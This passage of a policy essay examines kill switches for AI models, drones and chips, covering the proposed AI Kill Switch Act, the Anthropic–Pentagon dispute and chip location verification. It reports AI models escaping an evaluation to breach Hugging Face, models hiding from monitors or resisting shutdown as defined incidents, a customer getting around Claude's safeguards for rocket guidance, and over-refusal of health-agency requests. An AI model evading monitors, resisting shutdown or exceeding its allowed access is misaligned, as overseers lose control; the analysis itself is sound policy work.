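Microsoft had restricted a customer's access far more precisely nine months earlier. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit said the recordings had helped prepare airstrikes. Microsoft began a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity.

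Microsoft could target the cutoff so precisely because its customer was a ministry with a contract and named subscriptions. But it had not discovered the use by itself, because journalists with leaked documents had told it where to look. Microsoft said that it had not looked at the ministry's content, out of respect for customer privacy, and had relied on its own business records, including those on storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services. A provider that promises its customers privacy may need a similar leak before it can act.

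The publicity from the August article made the cut-off possible, but it also gave the unit seven weeks' warning. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, which was worth doing, but the unit still had the recordings and could look for another supplier. Someone who uses a chatbot to write weapons software has much less to move, and can take the finished code to a competitor's model the same day.

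### The AI Kill Switch Act

The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order companies to slow, restrict or shut down their most powerful AI systems in an emergency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July.

The bill would apply only to very large systems and companies. Developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or a product that contains it, and offer it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this revenue test could exempt a new model such as Fable 5, which earned nothing in 2025.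 The drafters presumably meant a company's revenue from all such systems. DHS could settle the point when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and then every year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps: slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Switching to an earlier version would have helped businesses that lost Fable 5 overnight. The company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

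Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order any proportionate action, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records of the system's behavior, and warn users where it could. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

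A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, most of the damage from a mistaken order might occur before a court heard the case.

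### Whether the bill would reach a weapons user

The definition of a covered incident mostly concerns AI systems that disobey. It covers interference by anyone or anything with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, a system that hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It also covers conduct that "a developer or operator" did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. A customer who uses a model for weapons is a different problem, because the model is doing what the customer wants.

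A group in Yemen used Claude to work on rocket guidance. The model did not resist a shutdown or hide from its monitors, and the known test killed nobody. Whether the model pursued an unintended goal depends on who its "operator" was, a term the bill does not define. If the operator was the group in Yemen, Claude was pursuing its operator's goal. If the operator was Anthropic, DHS could argue that neither the developer nor the operator intended the work, and that a customer who gets around the safeguards makes a model act against its developer's instructions.

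If the rocket had killed ten people, DHS would have a stronger argument, since Anthropic plainly did not intend the deaths. It would still have to show that the model's conduct caused them, even though people built and fired the rocket. So DHS might be able to order a shutdown over deliberate weapons use, but it could not be sure of this, and it would probably have to wait for an attack. Oddly, the bill requires DHS to consider milder steps when there is a "credible risk" of an incident, but allows an emergency order only after one has occurred.

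The clause that best fits misuse requires the ability to suspend the account of a user who may be breaking the law or the terms of service. But providers of hosted models can already do this, and DHS could order them to do it only after a covered incident.

The bill might not have applied to the events its sponsors cite. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as an answer to both the Anthropic case and the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass by testing, and the definition excludes anything that happens in structured tests. The same exclusion may cover the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an OpenAI evaluation with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. DHS could reply that the models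 had left the test by the time they reached another company's systems. That seems to me the more natural reading, but the bill's text does not settle it.

The bill mostly does not cover published weights. DHS must consider how developers make their weights available when it updates its definitions, but the bill does not restrict publishing them. A company that only posts weights for download does not obviously offer a "hosted service" or anything similar. A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers could fall under the bill if it earned enough. DHS could then order that company to stop, but anyone with a private copy could keep running the model.

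### Standards and graduated orders

Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". He wanted Congress to set criteria and a process before Washington treated models as assets that it can switch on and off. The need for criteria was more pressing because Anthropic was already in court with the government over an earlier decision to label it a "supply chain risk". That decision came after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between the order and the dispute, but without published criteria, outsiders could not check whether the government would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

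Lieu had asked some of the same questions before he introduced his bill. He and three other House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military intelligence risk, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The bill's sponsors argue that the government needs an option between doing nothing and banning a model. In their announcement, they say that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law", and they promise responses that match the severity of an incident, from a slowdown to a full shutdown. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares such controls to the brakes that let a car go fast. The Anthropic dispute gives the sponsors' argument some support, because a new filter resolved it.

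The bill, which came five weeks after Rozenshtein's article, would meet part of his objection. DHS would have to name an incident, report to Congress on why it gave the order, and defend it in court if the company sued. But DHS would only have to *consider* the graduated framework, and the bill doesn't define a proportionate response. The clause on concealment sets no minimum level of harm, so a model that hid something trivial from a monitor could expose its maker to an order. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still send another letter like the one of 12 June, with none of these safeguards.

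In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025, as introduced, would bring large data centres under security regulation and let ministers direct regulated firms when a cyber threat endangered national security. These provisions could affect a data centre that hosts an AI model, but the bill was written to protect networks from attack and set no test for withdrawing a model that a customer misuses.

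### The cost to defenders

The June order took away both of Anthropic's models from defenders, who could use them to find flaws before attackers did. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency only days before the order. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, argues that the order handicapped defenders without deterring attackers, who could turn to Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

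Ordinary customers lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Those that used the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same time. The businesses had no warning and usually no claim for compensation. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5.

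It is hard to say how much the outage weakened security. It lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Neither Rostoum nor the German Marshall Fund identifies an attack that succeeded because defenders had lost access. If, as Anthropic argued, weaker models could do everything that the bypass had exposed, defenders could use those models for the same routine work. The few organisations with Mythos 5 probably lost more, because it had abilities that they could not get elsewhere.

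### Allies and the precedent of GPS

Allied governments were more worried about the next order. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier objected that Washington had treated Europe like everybody else, telling Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, "We are a trusted partner." Canadian prime minister Mark Carney concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be cut off overnight.

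The worry predated the order. Nine days earlier, on 3 June, the Commission had published a package of measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, said in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) that Europeans had always known about this dependence but had never really felt it.

The US government does not accept the same risk for itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, issued a week before the order. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on for their missions. This is understandable for an army, but the maker of a model would then have no switch to use if it objected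 to what those forces did with it.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the position of the allies with the early years of GPS, the American satellite navigation system. For years the United States used a feature called Selective Availability to make the public signal less accurate, so that enemies could not use it to full effect. The US government's history of the feature, *Selective Availability*, explains that it could only be applied to the whole world at once. President Clinton ended it in May 2000, and the military turned to ways of denying GPS in a particular area during a war. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature.

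Europe still built its own system, Galileo. SpaceNews reports that the possibility of the United States shutting off GPS had been a major political argument for Galileo since the mid-1990s, although American officials insisted for years that a general shutdown was inconceivable. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars, and conclude that assurances from a single supplier are never fully credible, even among friends.

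Fear of a shut-off was only one of Europe's motives. Europe also wanted better accuracy and work for its own industry. But the comparison may understate the problem for AI. The United States never shut its allies off from GPS, but it did cut them off from Fable 5. The American military could also replace its global GPS switch with a local one because it knows where a battlefield is. A provider of hosted models has no equally good way to confine a cut-off to an enemy. Anthropic barred users in China before the order, yet in its own investigations it has found people in countries where it does not offer Claude reaching the model through intermediaries.

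Allies will also find frontier AI harder to copy than satellites. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most capable models, and Woodward and Rogoyski see no other state on a credible path to independence. As a cheaper safeguard, they recommend that a government spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to build the capacity to run open-weight or licensed models on its own machines for its most sensitive work, and keep copies of the weights in case the supplier withdraws them.

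That would protect a hospital or a power grid from a sudden order from Washington. It would also increase demand for capable models that outsiders cannot switch off, and developers that meet this demand by publishing weights cannot control who uses them. A government that carelessly cuts off friendly customers therefore weakens its ability to cut off hostile ones.

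## Can a model or machine still be switched off once the buyer runs it?

Unlike the provider of a hosted model, the maker of a model or drone that the buyer runs can stop it remotely only if the maker built in a way to do so and the buyer has left it in place. Some makers have such mechanisms, and a few have used them in wartime.

### What a remote switch needs

To switch off a system remotely, the maker needs a connection to it and a way to identify which unit or user to stop, for instance by serial number, account or location. The system must also be unable to run without permission, because otherwise the user can disconnect it and keep using it.

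A user can defeat a simple stop command by blocking the connection, because the system runs until the command arrives. A lease avoids this problem because the software stops after a set period, such as 30 days, unless the maker renews its permission. A user who controls the machine may still find and remove the code that checks the lease. Leases also have a serious drawback in war, since an enemy could disable the equipment by jamming the connection until the lease expires.

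Neither a stop command nor a lease renewal can reach a model on a closed military network. The model would still stop working when its lease expired, but few armies would want to depend on a model with a lease.

A maker would have no way to reach some drones in flight to stop them. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones that have no radio channel and instead trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, which makes them immune to jamming. Drones with an aiming module need no signal over the last stretch of flight.

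### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, on Anthropic's partners' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

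That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

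Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

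Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

Most of the written justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box that might contain back doors. He also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, and later explained that he was referring to a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic said at that meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

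Michael's other evidence was a conversation between an Anthropic executive and a military contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that Anthropic had submitted to the court, which identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. But he did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

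### Anthropic's lack of a switch

In April 2026 Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it could not do what Michael feared. Axios' *Anthropic* reported that the company said it could not see a model the Pentagon had deployed, had no technical means of controlling it, and had no kill switch.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a finished model after giving it to the Pentagon or a contractor. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one entirely. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the new model before the Pentagon approves it for operations. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

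This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, but the government did not rebut it and backed away from the claim about back doors. Anthropic's two prohibitions therefore depended on the customer keeping its promises. If the Pentagon had agreed to them and then quietly used Claude to pick targets for an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have had no technical way to stop it and might never have found out.

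### Two rulings on the same facts

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The law in the case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Without the claim about back doors, she wrote, the only concern specific to Anthropic was that the government did not trust it, largely because it had criticised the government in public. She concluded that the government had illegally punished the company for its speech. The government's conduct also made its stated fear hard to believe. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here", and other agencies were soon discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

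On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on restrictions that Anthropic admits it trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

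At the hearing in May, Katsas had already signalled that the lack of a kill switch might not decide the case in Anthropic's favour. He suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time switch, because the Pentagon would still be concerned that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In the opinion, the majority answered Anthropic's point about the missing switch by pointing to updates. Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version through training, and the Pentagon, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, a supplier that cannot change the model a customer already has still has control over that customer, because the customer needs the next one.

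The majority is right that this is a form of control, but it is much weaker than the switch Michael described. A new version cannot interrupt an operation that is running on the old one, and the Pentagon can test the new version, reject it and keep what it has. Testing would not catch everything, because testers can try only a sample of the requests soldiers might make. Lawfare reports that the government was worried about undisclosed guardrails in the model. But every supplier of a large model shapes it in training, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

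The majority had a better argument about refusals. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail. It makes little difference to a soldier who needs an answer whether the company has switched the model off or the model has refused the task.

The record contains little evidence of this happening in military use, though. In the example the government cited most often, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

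Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and thought it required deliberate subversion and deceit, so an openly stated contract term would not qualify. She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant.

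The two rulings are compatible because they apply different definitions, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in mid-November in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

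### The levers a vendor keeps

A vendor without a switch can still sue over a breach of contract or end the relationship, which matters to a customer that obeys courts and wants to keep buying. The Pentagon evidently thought Anthropic's terms would bind it, or it would not have fought so hard to remove them. But the vendor first has to learn of the breach, and on a closed network it depends on the customer, a contractor or a leak for that. Even asking can antagonize the customer, as happened when the Pentagon treated an Anthropic executive's question as a sign of disloyalty. A militia that obtained a copy through a front company would have no reason to care about the terms.

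A vendor that refuses to provide updates puts pressure on customers that need the newest model, which may include armies competing with other armies, and on companies that rely on the vendor for security fixes. But the pressure builds slowly, because the old copy works as well as it did when it was delivered. It is weakest against users whose task doesn't change. A group that already has software good enough to guide a drone into a truck can use the same version for years.

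Trained refusals are the only safeguard that stays with a model on a closed network. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and these refusals work without a connection to the company or any knowledge of who the customer is. They also apply to everyone, including people with good reasons to ask, as the health agency's experience showed. Refusals hardly work for dual-use tasks such as identifying vehicles in aerial photographs. A buyer that has the weights, rather than access through a contractor's locked-down platform, can also train the model to stop refusing.

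### Drones with a built-in map

Machines can be easier to restrict than models because many of them need location data or a service that the maker runs. DJI restricted its drones by location, which is called geofencing. From 2013 the drones carried a map of restricted zones, such as airports, and software that stopped them from taking off inside the strictest zones or flying into them. Geofencing needs a satellite position and an up-to-date map, but no live connection. In 2017, when ISIS was dropping grenades from consumer drones, DJI added large parts of Iraq and Syria to the map.

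Geofencing restricts users on both sides of a conflict. In March 2022 Ukraine asked DJI to block the drones that Russian forces were using. DJI replied that it could not deactivate individual drones. It offered to geofence Ukraine, but said that this would ground Ukrainian drones too and would not affect drones kept offline. DJI suspended sales in both countries that April, but both armies kept buying its drones through intermediaries. Russian programmers also distributed modified control software, known as 1001, which a technician could install to remove DJI's limits.

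DJI's no-fly zones blocked flights by ordinary American users until January 2025, when the company replaced them with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, as it had already done in much of Europe. DJI argued that the pilot is responsible for obeying the law and that regulators had never required it to block flights. Brendan Schulman, its former head of policy, objected that the change could have a large effect on safety, especially among pilots who do not know the rules. Days earlier, a small drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles. The change probably made little difference to armed groups, who could already get around the zones. It probably mattered more for careless or impulsive people, most of whom would not have tried to get around them.

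### Starlink's list of approved terminals

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, comes closest to meeting all the conditions for a switch. A terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, each one has its own identity, and SpaceX can see roughly where it is. But for years SpaceX had trouble telling whose each terminal was. Russian troops bought terminals through third countries and used them in the same areas as Ukrainian troops, so shutting down an area would have cut off both. By early 2026 Russian troops were also mounting terminals on attack drones, so that pilots could steer the drones from far away over a link that is hard to jam.

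SpaceX first restricted terminals that moved at high speed. In early February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government then introduced registration for terminals used by Ukrainian civilians, companies and military units, and SpaceX stopped serving unregistered terminals in Ukraine. Within days, Russian military bloggers were complaining of outages along the front. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time also lost their connections.

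Russian units turned to radio relays, Wi-Fi bridges, cables and Russian satellite terminals, which are generally slower or harder to move and hide. They also tried to get Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and Ukrainian officials warned that Russians were pressing the families of prisoners of war to do so. Ukraine regained some ground in the south that month. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Ukrainian forces were probably taking advantage of the outages. But the effect of the outages is hard to separate from that of other problems, such as Moscow's restrictions on Telegram, a messaging app Russian troops also used.

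This is the best example of a switch that hurt an army without shutting off its opponent. It worked because the rightful users' government could vouch for them and because Russia had no equally good substitute. A maker of drones or AI models can rarely count on either condition. The switch also left one company with a great deal of power. In 2022 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

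### Locked tractors and promised robots

In a smaller case from 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machines worth almost $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya, where the thieves could not start them because somebody had locked them remotely. The dealer knew which machines were missing and could track them by satellite. CNN's source, a local businessman, said that the thieves seemed to have found people to try to bypass the lock, and that they could still sell the machines for parts.

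It is unclear whether the bypass succeeded, but success was plausible. American farmers had for years used unofficial software, some of it from Ukraine, to get around Deere's restrictions on repairs. In August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated that someone with physical access could take full control of the computer behind a Deere tractor's display. The lock was mainly useful because it kept the thieves from using the machines during that spring's farm work, which may be most of what matters with a stolen tractor.

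In October 2022 six robotics companies, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They said they would review customers' intended uses where possible and explore technical features that could reduce the risk. The pledge did not commit them to building a kill switch, and it did not prevent buyers from doing what they wanted with robots already sold.

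Buyers also had other suppliers. Ghost Robotics, an American company that did not sign, sells four-legged robots to armed forces, and another firm had shown one with a rifle on its back a year before the pledge. In May 2024 the Chinese army displayed robot dogs carrying rifles at an exercise in Cambodia. They looked like Unitree's, although Unitree said it did not sell to the military. If they were Unitree's, the army could have bought them from a reseller. The pledge may still discourage a company's own staff and reputable customers, and it lets critics hold the signatories to their commitment.

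### Should civilian drones have to carry a switch?

One response is to require every civilian drone on sale to accept a shutdown order from its maker or the police. DJI's retreat from geofencing suggests that companies will not keep such limits voluntarily. A few companies make most ready-to-fly drones, so a rule that reached DJI alone would cover a large share of the market. It would hinder an attacker who flies an unmodified drone at a crowd.

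Anyone can build a drone without a manufacturer's kill switch by buying a frame, motors and a flight controller separately and installing free, open-source flight software such as Betaflight or ArduPilot. Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine are built from such parts. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones running ArduPilot to attack bombers at air bases deep inside Russia. A law could require a switch in the official version of such software, but users can edit the code and remove it. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict flight controllers and motors, which are also used in hobby aircraft and farm equipment.

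Compulsory switches would also give attackers a target. If one system can ground every drone of a certain make, anyone who breaks into it can ground them too, including those used by firefighters and rescue teams. Russian hackers did something similar to satellite modems on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. They broke into the management network of the satellite company Viasat and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. The modems accepted the commands because they came through the proper channel. Nvidia has raised the same objection to kill switches in its data-centre chips.

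Designers could limit this danger with a switch that works only over short-range radio, on one drone at a time. Police could then stop a drone over a stadium, but a hacker on another continent couldn't ground a fleet. The police would need to keep the codes secret, because a leak could make the switch useless or dangerous. The switch also wouldn't work against a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable or one that flies without any link.

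Compulsory kill switches could not keep drones out of a war, because armies and organised militias already build their own from parts or modify them. Switches would be more useful against criminals and lone attackers, many of whom would use off-the-shelf drones. But a legal requirement to restore geofencing around airports, prisons and large events would achieve much of the same benefit against these users, without grounding drones elsewhere. Somebody could tamper with the geofencing map, but the requirement would not create a command that can bring down every drone at once.

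## Could the chips themselves be tracked or disabled?

Large AI models run on thousands of chips in data centres, and Nvidia designs most of those chips. A built-in control would stay with the chip wherever the buyer took it and would work whatever model the chip ran. Congress is close to requiring a mild version of such a control for exported chips. A control could track a chip, switch it off, or make it renew a licence to keep working. Public debate often treats the first two as the same thing and overlooks the third.

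### How each mechanism works

Location verification checks that an exported chip is where its export licence says it should be. It relies on a private key, a long secret number that the manufacturer builds into each chip and that nobody should be able to read out. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number by using the key to compute a reply that nobody without the key could produce. The landmark's operator checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. Because the random number is new each time, a smuggler cannot reuse a recorded reply. The operator also measures how long the reply took and uses this to estimate roughly where the chip is. The check does not affect the chip's operation.

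With a renewable licence, the chip itself checks whether it is allowed to run. The licensor, which could be the chip's designer or a government agency, writes a short file containing the chip's identity and an expiry date, and signs it with a private signing key. The chip verifies the file when it starts up and from time to time afterwards. If the file is missing, forged or out of date, the chip slows down or stops. The signing key is the most important secret in this scheme. The chip needs the licensor's public key, stored where the owner can't replace it, and a clock that the owner can't turn back. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes a similar 2025 plan by Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips. Foster wanted regulators to track chips and stop them from booting without a proper licence.

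To switch off a chip remotely, the licensor only needs to send it one signed stop order over the network. The chip verifies the signature before it stops, so a stranger can't shut it down with a forged order.

A smuggler can keep a chip from responding to a location check by disconnecting it from the internet. Disconnection also defeats an off switch, as it does on other machines. It would not defeat a licence that has to be renewed online, but an honest customer's licence would also run out if their connection broke. After the US order of June 2026 cut allies off from Fable 5, few governments would be happy to buy data-centre chips that needed Washington's approval every month.

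All three also have to resist an owner with a laboratory, who can try to extract a chip's private key or tamper with its start-up check. If that takes weeks of skilled work per chip, unlocking 10,000 of them this way would be impractical. A flaw in the firmware, the basic software that runs the chip, would be much worse, because everybody could use it once one person had found it.

### What a ten-millisecond reply proves

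No signal can outrun light, which travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. If a reply arrives *t* seconds after the landmark sent its question, the signal has travelled to the chip and back in that time, so the chip can be no further away than

*d* = 300,000 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres.

A reply after 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds) therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The larger limit is safer for an inspector, because a smuggler could send the signal part of the way by radio, which is nearly as fast as light in a vacuum. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables take detours and equipment along the way adds delay. The time the chip takes to sign the number also adds delay, and each extra millisecond raises the limit by 150 km.

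Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, but a smuggler has taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. Its reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 17 milliseconds even through a vacuum, and 25 through fibre, so a reply after 10 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. The smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to receive the question, but it would have to forward it to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Because a smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considered the method hard to fool. It also considered the method precise enough for export enforcement, though much less precise than GPS. GPS signals are easy to fake, and according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, they are too weak to get through the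 walls of a data centre.

A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because the network may have been busy. A missing reply is even weaker evidence, since the chip may be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps offline for good reasons. Location is also harder to prove near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out that the chip is across the border. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie within the circle around each of them, but the nearest one matters most.

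Landmarks therefore have to be close to the big data centres. Transformer reports that IAPS estimates this would require 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, plus less than $1 million for the firmware update. That is cheap compared with the value of the trade being policed, but it excludes the cost of staff to follow up the alarms.

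A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could put it in an ordinary computer near the landmark and have that computer answer the location check while the chip worked elsewhere. Someone could also fool the check by secretly moving the landmark. Even a correct location does not identify the chip's user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or could belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Measuring distance cannot address that problem, but a US rule of November 2026 on rented computing power addresses part of it.

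CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most careful assessment of these trade-offs. It judges pings combined with physical inspections to be the most feasible approach, ahead of video inspections, inventory software and having owners mail in chips for examination. But it also identifies significant shortcomings that, in its assessment, have received too little attention. According to the paper, the system would produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. It recommends that an independent body certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer would have such a conflict because it earns money from the sales that a failed check would call into question.

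### How many chips are smuggled

CSET says AI chips indisputably reach countries that are not supposed to get them, including China, but nobody knows how many. The best-known figures come from journalists' investigations of particular deals or routes. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion in Nvidia chips to China over three months, after a brief stop in Southeast Asian ports. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. It also cites a New York Times report of a market vendor in Shenzhen who was arranging a shipment worth over $100 million.

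At the Russian deal's price of roughly $37,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy about 27,000 chips. This conversion is rough, and the cases can't be added into a total because they may overlap and include only what reporters found. But they show that smuggling can supply whole data centres. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Usually a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them to China, and the shell company then disappears.

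US authorities have tried a simpler kind of tracking. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that they hid location trackers in shipments they considered likely to end up in China. A hidden tracker can expose a smuggling route, but it is useless once somebody finds it, and authorities cannot put one in every shipment.

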